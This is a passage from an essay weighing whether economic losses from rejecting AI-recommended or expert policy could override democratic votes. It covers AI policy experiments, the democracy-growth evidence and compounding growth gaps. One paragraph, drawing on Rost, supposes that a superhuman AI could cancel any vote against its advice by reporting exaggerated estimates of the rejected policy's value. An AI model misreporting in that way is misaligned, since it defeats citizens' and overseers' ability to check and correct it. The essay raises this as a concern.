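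The experiment is decent evidence that AI can design a policy that people like better than familiar ones, at least in a small game. Most voters accepted the AI's proposal, so the result is not evidence that democratic choice leads to worse outcomes. The experiment could not easily have revealed such an effect, because its designers measured success in votes, and a rule that voters rejected would have counted as a worse rule.

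A further test suggests that voters are sometimes right to reject an AI's proposal. The researchers trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, its rule gave nearly everything to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and even the poorer players suffered. Overall, 57.2 percent of players preferred the first system's rule. Officials who imposed the second system's rule because an AI had designed it would have made the group poorer.

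The players could try both rules before choosing between them, which citizens can rarely do with policies such as tax systems. Real voters might therefore reject good proposals that the players would have accepted, but the experiment does not measure how often. Koster and colleagues say that their results do not support "AI government", and they would leave elected representatives in charge of implementing policies.

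### Tests of language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can write advice on almost any policy. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) tested whether three of them, GPT-4o, Command R+ and LLaMA 3, could turn evidence into recommendations for public agencies. Human judges found most of the recommendations coherent and highly relevant to the evidence, and subject experts rated the majority as actionable. But an agency could easily carry out a recommendation to cancel the sea wall and buy more pumps, even if that recommendation was wrong. Much stronger models have since replaced these three, so the ratings may well understate what AI can currently do.

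Other tests measure how well models understand policy. *PolicyLLM* (2026) introduces questions about public policy in China and the United States, and *POLIS-Bench* (2025) tests models on government tasks in two languages. *POLIS-Bench* describes evaluation in this field as "still in its early stages" compared with law, finance and health care. A model could know the flood regulations in both countries and still badly misjudge how a flood wall would affect household income.

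Estimating V(A) requires a test of consequences. For example, researchers could ask a model to predict the effects of policies that some cities are about to adopt, then check the predictions a few years later. Passing this test would show that the model's advice was good, but not how much of it voters would reject.

### Democracy and income per person

There is much better evidence on how political systems affect income, although it does not concern AI. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries between 1960 and 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. They estimate that after 25 years, a country that becomes and stays democratic has about 20 percent higher income per person than it would have had otherwise.

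Countries tend to democratize after an economic slump, so a simple comparison of incomes before and after would confuse the effect of democracy with recovery from the slump. To avoid this, the researchers estimate an equation of the form:

log income = β × democracy + past log incomes + country effect + year effect + error

The equation codes democracy as 1 or 0 and gives each of the previous four years' incomes its own weight. In the preferred version, β is about 0.79 percent. The weights on past incomes sum to 0.963, so most of any gain carries over into the following year. The long-run gain is therefore 0.79 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21 percent. The standard error is 7.2 percentage points, which puts the 95 percent confidence interval at roughly 7 to 35 percent. Other versions of the main equation give long-run gains between 10 and 36 percent.

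These figures depend on the assumption that countries that democratized were not already heading for faster or slower growth, once past incomes and lasting differences between countries are accounted for. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves call this assumption strong. As a check, they looked only at the part of the change in democracy explained by regional waves of democratization, and found a gain of about 25 percent. But a 2005 review of earlier research put democracy's overall effect on growth at "negative or null".

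If the estimate is right, L is negative when the alternative is an ordinary autocracy. A democracy with an income of $12,000 per person would have had about $10,000 without elections, so this comparison could not release anyone from the duty to obey its votes under any threshold above zero.

The estimate is for the combined effect of several institutions, including competitive elections and limits on the executive. It also describes an average democracy in a sample that includes Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal. Acemoglu and colleagues note that democratization in their sense would not turn North Korea into South Korea. We cannot infer from the estimate what a rich, long-established democracy would gain or lose by letting an AI system set one tax.

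### Autocracies as evidence about AI

Government without elections has usually made people poorer, but this may be for reasons that do not apply to government by AI. von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that one of the main weaknesses of autocrats has been processing information and making decisions, and that advanced AI could help them with both. He adds that rulers once had reason to share power with educated workers and large citizen armies, and would have less reason if machines did the work and the fighting. He is warning about dictators who use AI, not arguing for rule by AI.

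Autocracies also have an incentive problem that better information would not solve. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib set out a theory on which leaders spend money to keep the supporters they need. A dictator who depends on a few generals can buy their loyalty with private favours, while a leader who needs millions of votes finds it cheaper to provide roads and schools that everyone can use. An AI system would not need to buy anyone's loyalty, but whoever could retrain it or switch it off might expect favours. If those people were few, policy could serve them rather than the public, as in a dictatorship, even if the system's forecasts were excellent.

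Handing one decision to AI is also very different from abolishing elections. If an AI system set flood policy while citizens still elected a parliament and had a free press, they would keep many of the institutions that Acemoglu and colleagues credit with raising incomes. Democracies can also use AI, so the relevant comparison is between a government that must follow AI advice and an elected one that has access to the same advice. Better AI could raise incomes under both without widening the gap between them.

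This removes some evidence against AI rule, but it gives no reason to expect AI to govern well. There is no sample of AI-governed countries from which to estimate a β.

### Arguments about deferring to AI

Believing an AI system is different from obeying it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defines a position called AI Preemptionism, on which a person should let the verdict of a reliable AI system replace her own reasons rather than add it to them. Raz's account of authority is similar, except that a law replaces her reasons for acting, not her reasons for believing something. An engineer could accept an AI system's verdict that a wall is worth building and still think that a referendum forbids him to build it.

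The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line between advice and authority in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case discussed in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026). The court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but required warnings about its limitations and did not allow it to determine a sentence. Later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers who had very little information. If the court had let it determine sentences because of its supposed expertise, judges would have lost power to a program that lacked that expertise.

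Rost is mainly concerned with AI that far exceeds human abilities. He imagines giving such a system a narrow constitutional mandate, such as checking that states comply with treaties. People could suspend the mandate and would have to renew it periodically. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He thinks any such institution must meet six conditions, and he finds structural failures in four of them. Better design might fix two of the failures, but he sees no current solution to the other two, which are that citizens could not follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its power.

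He nevertheless calls the appeal to better outcomes "the strongest case for AI governance". He answers that someone independent has to check the outcomes. Legislators can tell whether a central bank has met its inflation target, but a vastly more capable AI system might change the economy so thoroughly that nobody else could tell what would have happened without it. People might need its help even to decide whether they were measuring the right things.

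This makes exaggerated alternatives an even more serious problem for the fixed and proportional gaps. If only the AI system can estimate what its rejected policy would have produced, it can cancel any vote against its advice by reporting a high enough estimate. A floor is less vulnerable, though a panel would still have to judge whether the system's policy would help the people below the floor. Rost's argument is also weaker against AI that is only moderately better than human advisers, because people could still check its record.

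In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) object to binding AI decisions. They consider a government that replaces elections with AI summaries of what citizens want. They argue that anyone can understand how officials count votes, but not how a language model turns millions of statements into a policy, and that a model cannot take moral responsibility for the result. They grant that good outcomes matter to legitimacy "to some extent". But they describe letting AI decide as "a new form of epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, and they worry that citizens would have no standing to resist a judgement they believed to be superintelligent. They would use AI to help people find what they agree on, and leave the decision to the people.

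*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes related work on how AI can make public decisions harder to question. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the public, and not just experts, should decide which values AI systems follow. They think the most promising answer is that expert control might coerce users illegitimately, though they say this requires showing that an AI system's values can coerce its users. By the same reasoning, an AI adviser that voters can ignore would be hard to object to until officials enforced its advice.

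Goldstein and Salib defend democracy for its results. They concede that the argument that voting pools information may weaken as technology improves individual predictions. They put more weight on error correction. Voters do not need to recognise the best policy in advance, because they can notice that things are going badly and remove the government. This works well if rejecting the sea wall leads to a flood, but less well for forgone prosperity, which people are unlikely to notice.

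Revel and Pénigaud's phrase "to some extent" is compatible with a threshold. So is an argument from results, which would presumably fail if the results became bad enough. But a brief search found no stated threshold in any of these works, nor any other figure for how much better AI would have to be before a democratic decision was no longer binding.

### How large a gap the evidence supports

None of the results above measures a loss from rejecting AI advice, and none shows that the loss is zero. The only one that measures a large effect on real people's incomes, the study of democratization, found that democracy did better than the alternatives that existed. Halstead's argument needs a procedure that would avoid severe injustice, and he never claimed to have found one. AI is an obvious candidate, but these results do not show that it would avoid such injustice.

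Any positive figure for the gap is therefore a supposition. If AI-recommended policy would raise a democracy's income by 20 percent, about as much as democratization seems to have done, and voters rejected all of it, the gap would again be 16.7 percent of the income the country could have had, which is below the 25 percent limit used earlier. For the gap to reach the rich country's 33 percent, the recommended policy would have to raise income by 50 percent, more than twice the estimated effect of democratization, and voters would have to reject all of it. A single policy could conceivably be worth that much, as in the open-borders forecast that Halstead cites.

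Researchers could estimate what towns lose by rejecting an AI-recommended policy without overruling any vote. If many towns held referendums on the same policy, researchers could compare those where it narrowly passed with those where it narrowly failed. Towns that voted 51 percent in favour probably differ little from towns that voted 49 percent in favour, so a later difference in income between the two groups would be a fair estimate of what the rejection cost. The method would not cover towns that rejected the policy by a wide margin, whose residents may have had good reasons. It would also take years to produce an answer, and officials would have to decide before then whether to respect the vote.

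## Whether persistent and compounding gaps cross the threshold sooner than one-time sacrifices

A vote that costs people very little in its first year can cost them a great deal over a lifetime. Suppose average income is $40,000 and voters reject a set of economic policies, so that income grows by 2 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent. After one year, average income is $40,800 instead of $41,000. The $200 difference is the same amount that a household loses each year without the sea wall. After 59 years, average income is about $128,700 instead of $171,700, and the gap has passed the 25 percent limit used earlier, although no single year added more than half a percentage point to it.

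### Three ways of counting

Three hypothetical losses illustrate the difference. In the one-time sacrifice, a country loses 10 percent of one year's output and then returns to the path it would have followed. In the persistent gap, it loses 1 percent of its output every year. In the compounding gap, it grows by 2 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent.

Suppose also that people vote on economic policy every year. A panel could charge each vote with only the loss it adds that year. It could look at the annual level, which is the gap in a given year between actual output and what the alternative would have produced. Or it could keep an accumulated total, adding up each year's loss as a share of that year's alternative output. For the compounding gap, the annual level after t years is:

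1 − (1.02 / 1.025)^t

| Way of counting | One-time sacrifice | Persistent gap | Compounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 10%, once | 1% per vote | Under 0.5% per vote |
| Annual level | 10% for one year, then zero | Always 1% | 10% after about 22 years, 25% after about 59 |
| Accumulated total | Stays at 10% | Equals 10% in year ten and 25% in year 25 | Passes 10% in year six and 25% in year ten |

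The one-time sacrifice looks worst when losses are measured per decision and mildest when they are added up over time. If the threshold is 25 percent, the one-time sacrifice never crosses it, while the compounding gap does on two of the three measures. If the threshold is 9 percent, the one-time sacrifice crosses it immediately, years before the persistent or compounding gap. A slow loss can therefore cross the threshold sooner only if the sudden loss is too small to cross it alone.

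### Small losses, one vote at a time

If the threshold applies to each decision separately, persistent and compounding gaps may never cross it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to distrust this result, quoted in *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012). He imagined just over a million people who choose, once for each of them, between giving that person an extra year of life and giving each of the others an extra minute. Choosing the minutes every time gives everyone about a million minutes, or nearly two years, since a year contains about half a million minutes. Choosing the year every time, which is tempting however many others would gain a minute, gives everyone only one year.

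Losses from separate votes can add up in the same way. If a country passes fifty laws that each permanently lower its income by 1 percent, it ends up almost 40 percent poorer. A panel that ignored every loss below 10 percent would uphold all fifty.

Applying the threshold to each decision separately also makes authority depend on how legislators package their decisions. A parliament could protect a ruinous programme by splitting it into ten bills, and officials who wanted to overrule ten harmless votes could treat them as a single programme. *The biggest problem with deontology* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who holds that whether behaviour is permissible cannot depend on whether it counts as one action or several.

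However, adding up the losses does not tell officials which law to overrule. *Ethics without Act-Sequences* (2009), a blog post responding to the philosopher Doug Portmore, describes his argument that a sequence of acts needs its own moral verdict because verdicts on the individual acts do not combine into one. If he is right, the fifty laws could be unacceptable together even though each was acceptable alone, and no particular law would have lost its authority. Officials might do best to show voters the total loss and ask them which laws to give up.

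One can also argue for judging decisions one by one. Aboodi (2019), in *Deontology, Individualism, Uncertainty*, defends the view that the moral status of a complex action comes entirely from its parts. Courts that convict a thousand people, each with a 1 percent risk of error, will probably punish about ten who are innocent. On this view, the convictions are still permissible if the evidence was strong enough in each case. But each defendant is a different person, protected by the requirement of strong evidence in her own case, whereas the fifty laws repeatedly take money from the same households. Theorists who care about individuals therefore have good reason to add up what happens to each one.

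### Cowen's case for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen has made the best-known recent case for taking slow losses seriously. In *The Case for the Longer Term* (2019), a Cato Unbound essay summarising his book *Stubborn Attachments*, he starts from the problem that most policies help some people and harm others. He thinks this problem nearly disappears when one society is much wealthier than another, because life in the wealthier one is better for virtually everyone, as it is in Denmark today compared with Denmark in 1930. Since only sustained growth produces so large a difference in wealth, he concludes that if the much wealthier society is better, the choices that sustain growth are good too.

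His examples show how much small differences in growth can matter. If the United States had grown one percentage point less per year from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have been the same as Mexico's. Two extra points of annual growth would make a country three times as rich after 55.5 years as it would have been without them. With the half-point difference in the compounding gap, the faster path is 31 percent ahead after the same period.

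Cowen also refuses to treat well-being as less important because it lies in the future. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Human Rights Case for Economic Growth* explains his image for the result, the Crusonia plant, whose yield keeps compounding. Over a long enough period, the yield grows so large that every small difference between plants becomes irrelevant. The Cato Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, a review of the book, states the resulting rule that we should always choose the growth path that is consistently higher.

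A democratic theorist should worry that an equal say will become one of those irrelevant differences. For Cowen, only absolute human rights limit the pursuit of growth, and he deliberately doesn't specify them. Whether or not an equal say on economic policy is one of these rights, the result is not a threshold view. If it is, no growth gap can override a vote. If it isn't, his argument seems to let any lasting growth gap eventually override one.

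Cowen draws much milder conclusions. He thinks the best way to help the distant future is to invest in good institutions, norms and rules, which could well include a habit of respecting votes. He also thinks economists know fairly well which policies damage growth but are much less sure which ones would raise it. Someone might favour a policy because it has a 2 percent chance of being the best one when every rival has a 1 percent chance. That is enough reason to recommend the policy, but hardly to impose it on people who have voted against it.

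His measure of wealth is broader than most measures of output because it includes leisure and environmental sustainability. If a country grows more slowly because its people voted for a shorter working week, the leisure they gained offsets part of the apparent gap.

The best argument for counting slow losses toward the threshold may be that they aren't visible in any single vote. Climate change is similar, since one year's emissions barely affect the temperature but a century's affect it greatly. Di Paola and Jamieson, in *Climate Change and the Challenges to Democracy*, argue that such problems expose existing weaknesses in liberal democracy and challenge its legitimacy. Lost growth is even easier to miss, because people can't see the hospitals a country would otherwise have built.

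### A total that never stops growing

If we add up losses over time without discounting or a time limit, every lasting gap eventually crosses any finite threshold. A persistent gap of 1 percent adds up to 25 percent of a year's output in 25 years and to a whole year's output in a century. A gap of one hundredth of a percent, or $4 on an income of $40,000, reaches 25 percent after 2,500 years. A supporter of this method would therefore eventually reach the same verdict as an instrumentalist on every permanent policy.

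Discounting can put a limit on the total. Suppose the panel reduces each year's loss by 3 percent for every year it lies in the future. The persistent gap then comes to:

0.01/1.03 + 0.01/1.03² + 0.01/1.03³ + … = 0.01/0.03 ≈ 0.33

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the persistent gap never adds up to more than a third of a year's output, but it crosses the 25 percent limit in year 47. At 5 percent, the total never exceeds 20 percent, so the vote always binds. The compounding gap's total approaches 480 percent of a year's output at a rate of 3 percent, and the rate would have to be almost 15 percent to keep it below the limit.

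These rates apply to shares of output. If the panel added up dollars instead, the persistent gap would grow with the economy at 2.5 percent a year, and the total would be infinite at any discount rate of 2.5 percent or less.

Uncertainty is a better justification for the discount rate than impatience. Cowen follows Parfit in denying that a benefit matters less just because it comes later, though he accepts discounting for money in many settings. The economist Noah Smith points out in *Book Review* (2019) that policies meant to raise long-run growth might lower it, and that this risk works as a kind of discount rate. Suppose a policy has a 60 percent chance of raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent and a 40 percent chance of lowering it to 1.5 percent. After 59 years, income without the policy would be about 9 percent below expected income with it, compared with 25 percent if the policy were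 sure to work.

According to the Foresight Institute's *Stubborn Attachments*, which records a talk by Cowen, the risk that civilization will not survive far outweighs economic growth on very long timescales. If so, a panel that added up losses over many thousands of years would mostly have to judge which procedure was less likely to end in catastrophe.

In some cases, a defender of thresholds has a better answer than discounting. The accumulated total can unfairly compare many years of losses with the value of a single vote. If experts must set taxes against the voters' wishes every year, the voters' loss of their say accumulates too.

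Suppose a year's say over economic policy is worth 5 percent of that year's output. Over a century, the persistent gap of 1 percent a year costs the country 100 percent of a year's output, but overruling the voters throughout would have taken away votes worth 500 percent. By this measure the persistent gap never crosses the threshold, however long it lasts, because each year's vote is worth five times the output lost that year. The compounding gap does cross it, since its annual level passes 5 percent in year 11 and its total overtakes the value of the lost votes in year 21. The one-time sacrifice of 10 percent crosses it in the first year if officials could have prevented the loss by overruling one year's vote.

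The sea wall is different, because the engineers would overrule the voters once and prevent thirty years of losses. The panel can reasonably weigh all $6,000 against that one vote. It therefore has to consider both how long a loss would last and how often officials would need to overrule people to prevent it.

### Whether voters can change course

Voters who are losing 1 percent a year can stop the losses. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought this was democracy's main advantage over government by a skilled elite. In *Democracy in America*, he says that aristocracies are far better at making laws, but that Americans benefit from "being able to commit faults which they may afterward repair". A bad official in a democracy also holds power for only a short time, and his successor is unlikely to share his faults.

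The advantage depends on two conditions. The first is that the community can survive its bad laws long enough to correct them, as Tocqueville imagines, but a country facing a storm surge may not. The second, as *Repairable Mistakes* points out in discussing him, is that the means of correcting mistakes still work. His argument also fits a growth gap badly, because the yearly losses all run in one direction and don't offset one another.

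In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tested how often voters change course by tracing more than 800 policies put to close referendums in US states since 1900. A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that narrowly failed. He found no sign that important policies were less persistent than trivial ones.

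Many of the failed policies passed in the next few years or decades, so voters do sometimes correct themselves, but little changed after that. Freitas-Groff argues that this is because people stop thinking about an issue once the referendum is over. He found no evidence that they come to like a policy because it is in place. He estimates that a policy's effect has a half-life of about 50 years. If a policy initially cost 1 percent of output a year and its expected cost halved every 50 years, the undiscounted total would be about 72 percent of a year's output. The results are less discouraging for taxes and for laws passed by Congress, where a weaker version of a failed proposal often passes later.

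These findings bear on an old dispute about whether silence counts as renewed consent. In *The Death of the Body Politic*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau says that yesterday's law does not bind today, but that a people that could repeal a law and does not is taken to confirm it. If so, a growth gap that lasts 59 years results from 59 years of fresh decisions, and nobody is bound by the original vote alone.

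Thomas Jefferson rejected this way of renewing consent. His 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, argues that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation can bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in under 19 years, and concluded that every law naturally expires after 19 years. He denied that the power to repeal a law was as good as an expiry date, because the people cannot assemble themselves, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts representatives. Freitas-Groff's results suggest that inattention is another obstacle to repeal.

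Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, replied the following year that expiring laws would throw property rights into confusion and discourage steady work. He saw no alternative to inferring consent where nobody expressly dissents. If he was right about the effect on work, Jefferson's remedy for old mistakes could slow growth. A country could avoid most of these problems by voting again every 19 years on policies the panel considered costly, while leaving them in force unless voters repealed them.

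Jefferson's 19 years could also limit how long losses are added up. The total from the persistent gap would then never exceed 19 percent, but the total from the compounding gap would reach 90 percent. A limit of one generation therefore protects votes that cause small constant losses but not those that slow growth for decades.

When voters decide afresh at each election, a panel should count only the losses that the next vote would cause, because only those can still be avoided. In year 20 of the persistent gap, the country has already lost 20 percent of a year's output, and overruling the voters cannot recover it. Past losses therefore cannot by themselves outweigh the next vote, though they are evidence of what will probably happen next.

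The effects of a single vote can outlast the next election. A four-year term of slower growth leaves output about 1.9 percent below the path it would have followed. If growth then returns to 2.5 percent, the gap stops widening but does not close. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that term costs about 62 percent of a year's output. If the country instead makes up a tenth of the remaining gap each year, the cost is about 16 percent, which is below the limit. The case for letting voters correct their own mistakes is therefore much stronger if such gaps close over time.

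After 22 years of slower growth, the country would need to grow by about 3 percent a year for another 22 years to return to its original path. Cowen's greatest doubt about his own argument is that the gains from progress may fade. If they do, the losses from a bad vote might fade too.

Elections cannot renew the consent of people who are not there to vote. Ekeli, in *Constitutional Experiments*, observes that future generations must live with today's decisions but cannot influence them. Voters in year 59 can choose faster growth from then on, but they cannot undo the slower growth they inherited. It is less clear whether they have a serious complaint. Madison thought that one generation may leave obligations to the next as long as the burdens do not exceed the benefits it passes on, and the voters in year 59 inherit an income more than three times what their predecessors started with.

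### Growing richer more slowly

A growth gap is hard to treat as a growing emergency because people keep getting richer. On the logarithmic measure of welfare described earlier, the loss increases by the same amount every year and reaches the 25 percent limit in year 59. On the steeper curve, the loss peaks at 2 units after about 45 years and then shrinks, so it never reaches the limit of 4 units, even though the income gap keeps widening.

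The result is more worrying for a poor country. If average income starts at $12,000, the gap from the same half-point difference in growth passes 4 units in year 14 and peaks at almost 7. Slower growth there means that people spend more years without decent food or medicine, and children who die in those years do not benefit when income later rises.

Cowen would object to judging wealth by comfort alone. He concedes that utilitarians have only modest reasons to want more wealth once people are comfortable, but he thinks wealth also brings creativity, discovery, and kinder workplaces. He may be right, but people disagree about these goods, which makes them a weak basis for telling comfortable voters that their decision no longer counts.

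It would also be very difficult to show that a vote had caused the gap. Suppose annual growth typically varies by about two percentage points around its trend, with each year independent of the last. Suppose also that the panel somehow knows that the alternative would have grown by 2.5 percent. At the usual 95 percent standard, it would need this many years of data to rule out bad luck:

(1.96 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 61

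By then, the gap would have passed 25 percent. In reality, the panel would have only an estimate of the alternative, and a country changes many policies in 61 years. Comparing many countries or towns would be quicker, but it would give only an average effect.

### Sudden losses that last

A one-time sacrifice usually hurts people more than a series of smaller losses that add up to the same share of output. On the logarithmic measure, with income otherwise constant, losing 10 percent in one year reduces welfare by about 5 percent more than losing 1 percent in each of ten years. On the steeper curve, it reduces welfare by 10 percent more. The difference could be far larger near subsistence, where a family that can manage on 1 percent less food for ten years may not survive a single year with 10 percent less.

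By definition, society returns to its path after a one-time sacrifice, but output can recover even when people and places do not. *Irreversible loss* (2022), by the political theorist Kai Spiekermann, gives three reasons to avoid some irreversible losses. Avoiding them keeps options open when the future is uncertain, people care about the survival of some things beyond their own lives, and present generations may owe it to later ones to prevent such losses. All three could apply to a vote that lets the sea destroy an old fishing town, even if national output recovers the next year.

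Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time does not run backwards. Even the income people forgo in a year of slow growth is gone for good. The more serious kind of irreversible loss closes off later choices or destroys something unique. Most forgone income does neither, since a comfortable household can buy a smaller kitchen this year and a larger one later. A drowned village cannot be replaced, so officials have a stronger case for stopping a vote that would drown one than for stopping a much costlier tax vote that people could reverse at the next election.

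### When duration matters in itself

If a comfortable household can save and borrow, losing $4,000 once is about as bad as losing $400 a year for ten years, apart from interest and the slightly greater strain of losing it all at once. Spreading the loss over ten years gives officials no better reason to overrule the vote, and it gives the household more chances to vote against the policy.

Duration matters more when it changes what a loss does to a person's life. Ten children who each miss one year of school can probably catch up, but one child who misses ten years loses her education, though the total number of missed years is the same. A panel that looked only at the total, or at each year separately, would miss this difference. A panel would need to track particular people over time, as Rawls did when he asked whether one group had borne the burden of unjust laws for many years.

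A long-lasting loss can also be evidence that something is wrong with the procedure, as repetition was for Locke in his "long train of abuses". The German jurist Ulrich Scheuner, in *Das Mehrheitsprinzip in der Demokratie*, held that a majority decision can bind the minority only if the minority can expect to form the government later. Thirty years of losses for the same people may therefore be a sign that they are one of Christiano's persistent minorities. The panel can check whether they are without estimating how much richer anyone would have been.

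But repeated votes can also give us more reason to defer to the voters. Suppose the coastal country votes on the sea wall every five years, and each time the engineers explain what flooding has cost. If the voters reject the wall six times in a row, the accumulated loss is $6,000 per household, enough to cross a threshold of $5,000. Yet the sixth vote is better evidence than the first that they understand the losses and prefer them to building the wall. A forgotten law that cost them the same amount over thirty years would deserve much less deference.
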